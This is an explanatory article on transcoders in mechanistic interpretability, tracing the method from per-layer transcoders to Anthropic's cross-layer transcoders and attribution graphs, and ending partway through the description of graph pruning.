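# From per-layer transcoders to Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

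## Per-layer transcoders and the first method for tracing circuits with them

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate a language model's MLP layer in a form that people can read. Transcoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's weights and internal activity how it computes its answers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed how to follow a computation from one transcoder to the next. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a larger version of the method and used it to draw diagrams of what a Claude model does on single prompts. The 2024 paper already contains much of this method in a simpler form.

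### Transformers, features and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a vector at every token position, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It has 768 entries in GPT2-small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the early experiments.

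A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head assigns a weight to every position up to the current one (these weights are the attention pattern), applies a fixed linear map to the vectors there, and adds the weighted sum to the current position. The MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, then processes each position separately. For the vector x at one position:

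x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here σ is a nonlinear function. The simplest common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The entries of σ(W_in x + b_in) are the neurons. Each MLP layer of GPT2-small has 3,072 of them.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts rather than one. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features then have to overlap, so reading one feature picks up a little of the others. This works because most concepts are absent from most text, so overlapping features are rarely active together. Superposition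 is not the only possible cause, though. Shi and colleagues point out that even features at right angles to one another make neurons polysemantic if they aren't aligned with the neuron axes.

Researchers usually try to undo the mixing with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE converts a vector from inside the model into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero, and is trained to rebuild the original vector from that list. Each entry in the list is called a feature. A feature is active on few inputs and often stands for a recognisable concept.

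A circuit is the set of parts and connections in a model that produces a particular behaviour. The first circuits researchers mapped in language models were made of whole attention heads and MLP layers. GPT2-small has only 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so each takes part in many unrelated computations, and a diagram at that scale leaves out most of the useful detail. Features look like better parts, provided researchers can work out how one feature affects another.

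### Why sparse autoencoders make poor circuit parts

An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the model. It has no account of how the MLP layer produced that vector. Suppose one SAE feature sits before an MLP layer, with activation z and decoder vector d (the direction it writes to), and another sits after the layer, with encoder vector e (the direction it reads from). To first order, the effect of the first on the second is

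z × (e · J(x) d), where J(x) = W_out D(x) W_in.

J(x) is the layer's Jacobian, the table of its local slopes, and D(x) is a diagonal matrix with the slope of σ at every neuron. Those slopes depend on the whole input x. If a single ReLU neuron lies between the two features, the first feature has no effect on prompts where the rest of x holds the neuron well below zero, because the slope there is 0, and has its full effect on prompts where the neuron is already on, because the slope there is 1. An SAE feature is usually a combination of very many neurons, so its effect on the next feature depends on thousands of these slopes.

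One can still compute the effect on a given prompt. In the March 2024 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Batson, Chen and Jones scored each SAE feature by multiplying its activation by the dot product of its decoder vector with a gradient. They gave an 18-layer model the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and took the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for "basketball" and "golf". The one feature that stood out was most active on words such as "layup" and "point guard". This result is useful, but the gradient is specific to that prompt, so one can't tell from it whether the same connection would matter on another. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a choice between keeping every neuron, which makes circuits too large to handle, and relying on gradients, which produces circuits that mix up local and general behaviour.

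### The transcoder

Their way out was to replace the MLP layer itself. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) takes the same input x as the MLP layer and has to produce the same output, through a wide hidden layer in which few units are active:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of feature i, and column i of W_dec is its decoder vector. A feature takes the dot product of its encoder vector with the input, adds a bias, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and writes its decoder vector scaled by whatever is left. Training minimises

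‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ ‖z(x)‖₁.

The first term is the squared error against the true MLP output. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of features active on a token, low, but they penalize the sum instead because a count has no useful gradient. With a larger λ, fewer features are active and the transcoder reproduces the layer's output less accurately.

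A transcoder has the same equations as an SAE trained on MLP outputs, and nearly the same loss. The only difference is the input: the SAE reconstructs the MLP's output from that output, while the transcoder predicts it from the MLP's input. The transcoder therefore has to carry out the layer's computation. Each of its features depends on the MLP's input through a single nonlinearity, whereas an SAE feature depends on it through the nonlinearities of thousands of neurons.

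Dunefsky and colleagues credit two earlier proposals for the architecture. The first is "MLP stretchers", a side experiment in an open-source project on a six-layer model, which gave decent-looking dictionaries but went no further. The second is "predicting future activations", a short note by Templeton, Batson, Jermyn and Olah in the January 2024 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. It lists three variants, one of which takes in the residual stream before the MLP layer and predicts that layer's final output. Templeton and colleagues could not yet say whether the features were better or worse than those of an SAE. They already saw an advantage for studying circuits, because a feature's input and output weights connect directly to the residual stream, and so to earlier and later layers. Dunefsky and colleagues also thank Joshua Batson, later a senior author of Anthropic's 2025 papers,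 for a discussion that inspired the work. They added a worked-out method for tracing circuits and tested it.

### The attribution formula

The derivation is short. The residual stream that reaches a later MLP layer is a sum: the token's embedding, plus the output of every earlier attention head, plus the output of every earlier MLP layer. Replace one of those MLP outputs with its transcoder's approximation, which is itself a sum of decoder vectors d_i, each multiplied by its activation z_i. A later feature j takes the dot product of its encoder vector e_j with the whole stream. Since a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, the share of feature i in the input to feature j is

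z_i × (d_i · e_j).

The first factor, the activation, depends on the input, while the second, the dot product, depends only on the weights of the two transcoders and is the same on every prompt. For example, if the dot product is 0.5, feature i contributes 1.5 on a prompt where its activation is 3, 0.5 where its activation is 1, and nothing where it is inactive.

With transcoders, an analyst can use dot products alone to find what a feature responds to in general, then multiply them by the activations to find what activated it on a particular prompt. SAEs don't allow this separation across an MLP layer. The list of general connections is long, and some large dot products connect features that are never active together, a kind of interference that Anthropic's papers later had to address. The list for one prompt is much shorter because few features are active.

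The fixed factor alone predicts which earlier features contribute most to a later one fairly well in some cases and poorly in others. The researchers took a layer-5 feature in GPT2-small and ranked the layer-0 features that feed it, once by dot product and once by average contribution over a set of texts. The two top-ten lists shared six features. For a layer-8 feature and its layer-2 inputs, the top-ten lists shared three features, and the overlap between the top-fifty lists was 14%.

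LayerNorm complicates this calculation because it rescales the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer by an amount that depends on the vector itself. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the scale computed on the prompt as a constant. Every earlier feature's contribution is then multiplied by the same prompt-dependent number, so the ranking of causes doesn't change.

### Paths through attention, and the search for them

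A feature at one token often depends on something several tokens back, and only attention can carry it across. If a head gives weight A to the earlier position, and W_OV is the fixed matrix the head applies to what it copies, then the contribution of feature i at the earlier position to feature j at the current one is

z_i × A × (e_j · W_OV d_i).

With activation 3, attention weight 0.4 and a dot product of 0.5, the product is 0.6. The method takes A from the model's run and holds it constant. This was a common workaround at the time, but the result shows only what information the head moved, not why the head attended to that position.

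An active ReLU feature's activation equals its input, which is a sum of contributions from earlier in the model plus a bias, so the analyst can repeat the step. Suppose an earlier feature contributed 2.4 of feature i's activation of 3. Then the path from that feature through feature i accounts for 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 of the 1.5 that reached feature j.

Following every such path is out of the question, since their number multiplies at each step. Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search that works backward from the feature under study:

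1. Score every earlier feature and attention head, at every position, by its contribution to the target, and keep the k largest.
2. Treat each of these as a new target and score its own causes. That gives up to k² longer paths, of which the search again keeps only the k with the largest contributions.
3. Repeat until the paths are as long as desired, then merge them into one graph and add up the contributions wherever paths share a node or a connection.

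Extra nodes account for the transcoders' errors, the biases and the discarded paths, so that the contributions still sum to the correct total. Greedy search can miss many weak causes that may together outweigh a few strong ones, and it discards any path whose first step is small. In a case study of a feature for the word "caught", the researchers found that their search had failed to capture the full behaviour.

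A path ends at the tokens. To find which tokens activate a feature, the method takes the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which gives a list of scores called a de-embedding. For one layer-0 feature in GPT2-small, the highest-scoring tokens were pieces of Polish surnames. Computing a de-embedding requires only weights, not text, and it works best for features in the first layer, where the embedding has been through little processing.

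### Tests on small models

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. These models are very small by present standards and the results are now mostly of historical interest, but they showed that the approach was worth pursuing.

One worry was that transcoders would perform worse than SAEs because their job is harder. To test this on layer 8 of GPT2-small, the researchers trained both kinds at a range of sparsity settings, replaced the MLP layer's output with each one's output, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. To their surprise, the two performed about equally well at similar sparsity, with transcoders perhaps slightly ahead. Replacing all twelve MLP layers at once hurt predictions far more, since the errors of individually good approximations can add up. The model's average loss rose from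 3.59 to 4.23 nats, which means that the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by nearly half.

They rated the interpretability of 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features interpretable against 38 of the SAE features. This suggests that transcoder features are not much less interpretable than SAE features, though a gap of three in fifty is no evidence that they are more so. Since only transcoders offer the two-factor formula, they did not need to be more interpretable to be worth using.

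The circuit method got a stricter test in the form of blind case studies. The analyst had to work out what a feature responds to from weights and connections alone, without seeing the text of any prompt. Feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT2-small shows how this went. On one prompt the feature was strongly active at token 37, and the search traced its activation to several sources:

- At token 37 itself, two layer-0 features whose de-embeddings were semicolons.
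- At token 36, a feature whose top tokens were years such as 1973 and 1966.
- At token 35, a layer-6 feature that took its input mainly from features for surnames.
- At token 31, a feature for an opening parenthesis.

The researchers guessed that the feature responded to semicolons between references in an academic citation. They then looked at the texts that activated it most and found these semicolons. The feature also activated more weakly on semicolons in other parentheses, which they had not predicted. In another blind study, they guessed wrong about a feature that responds to economic statistics. A correct guess is decent evidence about the transcoder but weaker evidence about GPT2-small itself, because the model's own MLP layers might produce the same output by other steps.

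Dunefsky and colleagues' last test was a behaviour that other researchers had already mapped at the level of attention heads and MLP layers. Given "The war lasted from the year 1737 to the year 17", GPT2-small favours endings greater than 37. The team found that a few transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance on this task, while feature 5315 in the layer-10 transcoder reduced it.

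### How transcoders have compared with autoencoders and neurons since

Parity with SAEs soon began to look like an understatement. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had a language model write a description of each feature from sample texts, and then measured how well a language model could use the description to predict where the feature is active. They also tried a skip transcoder, which adds a plain linear map from input to output so that the sparse features need not spend effort on the part of the MLP layer that is linear anyway. For Pythia-160M, with 32 active features per token, they report:

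| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out the right tokens ("fuzzing") | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Picking out the right texts ("detection") | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Predicting activation strength ("simulation") | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Increase in the model's loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

Transcoder features were clearly easier to describe than SAE features, and their descriptions were more accurate at weak activations. The plain transcoder increased loss slightly more than the SAE did, and only the skip transcoder beat the SAE on every row. For the two larger models in the study, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, the comparison includes only skip transcoders. Paulo and colleagues ran no circuit experiments, but they expected skip transcoders to do better there too. However, a circuit diagram shows only the sparse features, so it leaves out whatever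 passes through the skip transcoder's linear map.

Studies disagree on whether transcoders are more faithful than SAEs. Shi and colleagues note that Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries, found transcoders worse than SAEs on MLP outputs, contrary to the 2024 result. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, found them equal or modestly better in all six places it tested. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison because its model's MLP layers are sparse by construction, so the features each method finds can be checked against the true units. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its features were considerably closer to the true units. This result may not carry over to ordinary language models.

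Two papers from 2026 challenge the need to replace neurons with transcoder features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from SAE features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features are near-copies of single neurons, with matching encoder and decoder vectors. These copies account for more than half of all feature activations in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models.

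These copies also seem to account for most of the transcoder's faithfulness to the MLP. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's local slopes with those of the real MLP layer and found a similarity of about 0.3. The neuron copies alone reached the same figure, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. When they trained a second transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were neuron copies. Using only the few dozen most active of the model's own neurons, corrected with one trained linear map, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the MLP output less exactly.

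This weakens the idea that a transcoder uncovers the model's true units, at least in late layers. It does less damage to the two-factor formula, which needs only sparse units with fixed read and write directions, and strongly active neurons come close to that. The remaining features still have some value. For common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was active on the phrase about three times in four, and the best-matching neuron almost never. On a prompt that asks for the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B had three polysemantic neurons active in layer 22, and the transcoder had features for "red" that mixed two to four neurons each. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

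## Features that write to every later layer

When researchers trace a circuit through per-layer transcoders (PLTs), they often find a chain of features that represent the same thing. A Copenhagen feature in one layer activates a Copenhagen feature in the next, which activates another in the layer after that. Such a chain takes a long time to read, and if one transcoder lacks the feature, the trace stops there. Anthropic addressed this with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single Copenhagen feature can replace the whole chain. However, a CLT can also skip steps that the original model takes.

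### Why the same feature turns up in many layers

This is partly because models keep amplifying what they have already computed. In many transformers, the vectors in the residual stream grow rapidly from layer to layer, and each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. Anything written only once therefore shrinks relative to the rest, so later MLP layers have to write it again at a larger scale. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), the first of Anthropic's two papers that month, reports this growth in an 18-layer research model. Other researchers had already seen it in GPT-2 and Pythia.

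Models can also compute one feature in several layers at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note from Anthropic, calls this cross-layer superposition. Every layer adds its output to the same stream, so two neighbouring MLP layers work almost in parallel. Both read the output of all the layers before them, and the second also reads the output of the first. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can spread one step over several layers, much as it spreads one feature over many neurons.

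In a hypothetical example, features 1 and 2 stay in the residual stream for five layers while two MLP layers combine them into feature 3. Training a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each layer would produce 13 features, though the ideal diagram has three, and most of the arrows would only link copies of the same feature. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) suffer less from this duplication because each one models only what its MLP layer adds, so it needs no copy of a feature that merely stays in the stream. But PLTs still need a copy of a feature in every layer that amplifies it or helps compute it.

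### From crosscoders to cross-layer transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues' remedy was the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained jointly on several layers. They compared one crosscoder for the whole residual stream of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. Given the same total number of features, the crosscoder did substantially better, so the layers share a lot of structure. But it needed more computing power than the SAEs to reach the same loss, about twice as much at large budgets.

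This basic crosscoder reads from all layers, including late ones, so it can't describe a computation that runs from early layers to late ones. The note therefore includes variants that follow the order of the layers. In the strictest, which Lindsey and colleagues named the "cross-layer transcoder", each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They also suggested combining it with the attention patterns from the model's run on a given prompt, as the 2025 papers do.

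An analyst can use features that write to every later layer to trace a late effect directly to the early layer where the feature first appeared. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the resulting causal account "likely differs from that of the underlying model" and left the problem for later work.

A crosscoder feature may also belong to fewer layers than its decoder vectors suggest. *fmxcoders* reports that a feature in a standard crosscoder has decoder vectors of similar length across layers, but that on average only one or two layers effectively drive its activation. This finding doesn't apply directly to CLTs, because each CLT feature reads from a single layer by design.

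### The 2025 architecture

Let x_ℓ be the residual stream that enters MLP layer ℓ, and y_ℓ that layer's true output. The CLT computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU returns its input unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. Training sets a separate threshold for each feature. The CLT differs from earlier transcoders in the second line, where, for example, features from layers 1, 2 and 3 all contribute to the reconstruction of the third MLP output, each through a decoder vector specific to layer 3. In a model with 17 MLP layers, a first-layer feature has 17 decoder vectors and a last-layer feature has one.

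Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, both summed over all layers:

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i)

Here a_ℓ,i is the activation of feature i in layer ℓ, and d_ℓ,i is the concatenation of all that feature's decoder vectors. Including the norm of d_ℓ,i stops the CLT from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and scaling up decoders to match. The tanh function is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1. If c and the decoder norm are both 1, the penalty is 0.76 for an activation of 1, 0.995 for an activation of 3, and barely higher for an activation of 10. The total penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features.

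Compared with the transcoders of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the changes are:

| | Per-layer transcoder, 2024 | Cross-layer transcoder, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Features read | The input of one MLP layer | The input of one MLP layer |
| Features help to reproduce | That layer's output | The outputs of that layer and all later ones |
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
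| Sparsity penalty | Sum of activations | Tanh of activation times decoder length |
| Training | Each layer separately | All layers together |

JumpReLU and the tanh penalty also work in PLTs, so the essential change is the extra decoders. The only adjustment the 2024 attribution formula needs is to replace a feature's single decoder vector with the sum of its decoder vectors for all layers before the receiving feature's layer.

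Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on the 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88, or roughly five active features per MLP layer. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235. When the researchers replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model with the CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same half the time. They had left out tokens that the model predicted easily, so the original and modified models would agree more often on ordinary text.

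### Comparison with per-layer transcoders

An attribution graph shows the direct effects between tokens, features and outputs on one prompt. For a capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the answer, weighted by influence, had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Each dictionary had 10 million features in total.

Graphs also contain error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce. The replacement score is the share of the prompt tokens' influence on the output that travels only through features, not error nodes. On the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the CLT scored 0.61 and the PLTs 0.37. These scores and the path lengths above each come from a single example prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also plot averages over a larger set of prompts, without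 giving the numbers, and the CLT does better on those too.

On the same sentence, the two had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78. That score measures how much of each node's direct input does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to influential nodes. The replacement score compounds the losses along the whole path. If every step keeps 80% of the influence, a two-step path keeps 64% and a four-step path keeps 41%. Much of the CLT's lead may therefore come from having shorter paths rather than from explaining each step better, and shorter paths are an advantage only if the model's own computation is that short.

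The CLTs' lead over PLTs has held up in replications, though it looks smaller. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic and four other groups, compared the designs on GPT-2, using PLTs four times as wide so that both kinds had roughly the same number of parameters. CLTs generally achieved better replacement scores at a given sparsity, but PLTs were "not dramatically worse". Skip transcoders, from which Paulo and colleagues had expected better circuits, reconstructed GPT-2's MLP outputs more accurately than plain PLTs but had no clear advantage in replacement score. They did somewhat better on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, though still not as well as CLTs.

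The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows both the appeal and the risk of CLTs. The PLT graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT merges into features in layer 1. But in the PLT graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it also happens in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

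### What a cross-layer transcoder costs

A CLT has more decoder weights than PLTs with the same number of features. The ratio is about half the number of layers in the model, or roughly nine for an 18-layer model. But a CLT needs fewer features to reach the same quality. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better than PLTs on some measures and comparable on others. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a common data-centre chip. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

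Anthropic did not release its training code, but others have since made CLTs practical on open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library used to train a CLT of about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the storage needed for that run's recorded activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, cut the time for each training step by a factor of 2.9, mainly by skipping the decoder weights of inactive features and reducing traffic between chips. The CLT they compared with other designs, built for Qwen3-8B, leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, and allowing twice as many active features lowers this only to about 25%. The CLTs of Draye and colleagues leave 20% to 30% unexplained.

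### Steps that go missing

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that the extra decoders can hide real computation. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

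e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Neuron e is 1 when a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. Neurons f, g and h work the same way, so e + f is 1 exactly when a XOR b holds, and g + h is 1 exactly when c XOR d holds. The second layer has a single neuron, ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 when both hold and 0 otherwise. The network takes two steps, and the second depends on the first.

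A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but it did so with eight first-layer features and never activated a second-layer feature. Four of the eight respond to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and they write the final answer straight into the second layer's output. The CLT had in effect learned a table of answers. Cutting the connection between the layers destroys the result in the real network, but that connection does nothing in the CLT's version. PLTs for the same network recovered both steps of the computation.

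Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that a CLT would stay close to the model's own steps because it has to match every layer's output, not just the final answer. This experiment undermines that Anthropic safeguard, because the CLT matches every output and still skips a step. However, a table of answers is easy to learn for 16 inputs and would be far harder for ordinary language.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while PLTs they trained under matching conditions had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas in PLT graphs they built up steadily with depth. We would expect both patterns if CLTs skip steps. However, a CLT that correctly merged chains of duplicates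 into their first member would also concentrate its features in early layers.

Zhuo and colleagues found a milder pattern in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Their method allows 360 active features per token, which training divides among the layers. Layer 16 received the most, 14.4, and is close to where the MLP outputs are hardest to reproduce. Layer 3 received 13.8, far more than expected given how hard its output is to reproduce, and layer 36 received only 0.9. Early features evidently help reconstruct the late layers' outputs in this model too, but the middle layers still have many active features.

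The most telling example is Gemma 2 2B reciting the MIT licence, a standard open-source software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, one group of late features promotes forms of the word "sell", while another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes present-tense verbs. Based on this graph, the model seems to combine general grammar with a little memory of the text. In the CLT graph, the "sell" features connect mainly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers, which suggests pure memorisation.

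The ICML study offers some evidence for the PLT account. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers pushed these features in the opposite direction, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and a similar change occurred on a licence they had made up. The original model therefore responds to something general about verb form, and the researchers found no counterpart for it in the CLT. They concede that nobody knows the true circuit. The two dictionaries also came from different teams, so some of the disagreement may not come from the cross-layer design.

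PLTs can also mislead. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a single-layer transcoder on a network that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature just for that input, though the network treats it like any other. Olah thinks a PLT can depart from the network's computation only to a limited extent, because it replaces one step at a time and must produce the right result after each. That limit does not apply to a CLT feature that writes to later layers.

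### Why training favours shortcuts, and what might help

Training encourages a CLT to skip steps because extra decoder vectors add little to the sparsity penalty. For example, a feature with an activation of 1 might write a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers. Ignoring the tanh, summing the vectors' lengths gives a penalty of 16, the same as for 16 separate features with one decoder vector each. Concatenating the vectors and taking the length of the result gives a penalty of √16 = 4. The 2024 crosscoder note summed the lengths, while the 2025 CLT penalty uses concatenation. Lindsey and colleagues had already noted that concatenation gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active features, but they recommended it only where finding layer-specific features is unimportant.

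The obvious fix is to go back to adding up the lengths, which the ICML researchers consider the most promising near-term experiment. One person who had tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported in an online comment that it made little difference to how the active features were spread over the layers. The tanh may explain this. With c set to 1, the penalty for the feature with 16 decoders is tanh(4) = 0.999 under the end-to-end rule and tanh(16) = 1.000 when the lengths are added up, while the total penalty for 16 separate features is 16 × 0.76 = 12.2. Adding up the lengths can make a substantial difference only if c is small enough to keep most features on the steep part of the curve. The commenter's result is informal and concerns the number of active features rather than faithfulness.

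Another proposal is to limit how many layers a feature may write to, for example to five. In an 80-layer model, this would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers, but a long chain of duplicates would again need several features. Lindsey and colleagues tried similar limits on crosscoders in 2024. Performance changed fairly steadily between the per-layer version and the unlimited one, so no limit kept most of the benefit while using little compute.

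Olah suggests training transcoders to match the MLP layer's local slopes as well as its outputs. This removed the false feature in the absolute-value experiment, but that experiment had only one layer, so there were no steps to skip.

It is still unclear how much faithfulness CLTs lose in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the 18-layer model and checked whether its replacement reacted similarly, CLTs and PLTs did about equally well, which suggests that the extra decoders do little harm overall. Newer work on training CLTs hasn't tested this. Zhuo and colleagues cite the objection, but they keep the end-to-end length and judge their CLTs by reconstruction error, replacement score and completeness score. None of these measures would reveal a skipped step. The CLT for the XOR network reconstructs everything perfectly, so its graphs would contain no error and would get perfect scores.

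## How an attribution graph is built for one prompt

To draw an attribution graph, researchers run a language model on one prompt, rewrite that run in terms of transcoder features, and calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. Dunefsky and colleagues did much of this with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Anthropic's version uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and matches the model's output exactly, but only because it adds back the CLT's errors. It also takes the attention patterns as given.

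### From a replacement model to a local one

The first step is to replace each MLP layer's output with the CLT's reconstruction of it. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. It keeps the original attention layers, which compute their patterns as usual. The 18-layer model's replacement agreed with the original half the time in a test that included only tokens the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter excludes easy tokens and every token the original got wrong, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on ordinary text.

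An agreement rate of 50% is too low for explaining particular answers. Part of the problem is that errors build up. The CLT learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer receives a residual stream that earlier layers have already distorted. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and its normalisation denominators (the numbers by which each layer divides the residual stream to rescale it).
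2. They hold the attention patterns and denominators constant at the recorded values.
3. At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.

On this prompt, the local replacement model produces exactly the same outputs as the original model. The only remaining nonlinear step is each feature's activation threshold, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier in the model.

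The third step guarantees an exact match for any CLT, so the match is not evidence that the two models take the same steps. Even with a CLT that produced only zeros, the models would match because the corrections would supply every MLP output. The models can diverge when someone changes an early feature, because the original MLP layers respond to the change while the corrections stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and may differ from it elsewhere. They measure mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing both models and comparing the effects.

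### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- Token nodes stand for the embeddings of the prompt's tokens.
- Feature nodes stand for the features active at each token position.
- Error nodes stand for the corrections, one for each layer and position.
- Output nodes stand for the most likely next tokens.

Token and error nodes have no incoming edges. For an error node, this means that the graph contains no account of where its contribution came from. The edge from feature s to feature t is

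edge(s→t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ (d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ e_t).

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s,ℓ is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t's. J_ℓ is a Jacobian that describes how a change in the residual stream after layer ℓ, at the position of s, affects the input of t.

To compute J_ℓ, the researchers work backward from t through the original model, using a stop-gradient to treat the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs as constants. The remaining routes run through the residual stream, which carries vectors forward unchanged, and the linear maps of the attention heads, scaled by the frozen attention weights. J_ℓ adds up all these routes. If the only route is the residual stream, J_ℓ only changes the scale, and the edge is the 2024 product of activation and dot product, summed over several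 decoder vectors.

Suppose a layer-3 feature has an activation of 2, and its decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 give products of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 with a layer-6 feature. The edge between the two features is 2 × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 1.6. If a token node adds 0.5 and an error node adds −0.3, the total input to the layer-6 feature is 1.8. If its threshold is 1, the feature is active. Without the layer-3 feature, its input would be only 0.2, so it would be inactive.

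### Pruning and grouping

Roughly a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To cut the graph down, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its total influence on the output along all paths. They first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the example, the inputs have sizes 1.6, 0.5 and 0.3, so the layer-3 feature's share is 1.6/2.4, or 67%. If the layer-6 feature has a 30% share in an output node, the strength of the path through both features is 0.67 × 0.3 ≈ 0.2.

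Let A be the matrix of these shares. Then A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The sum is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

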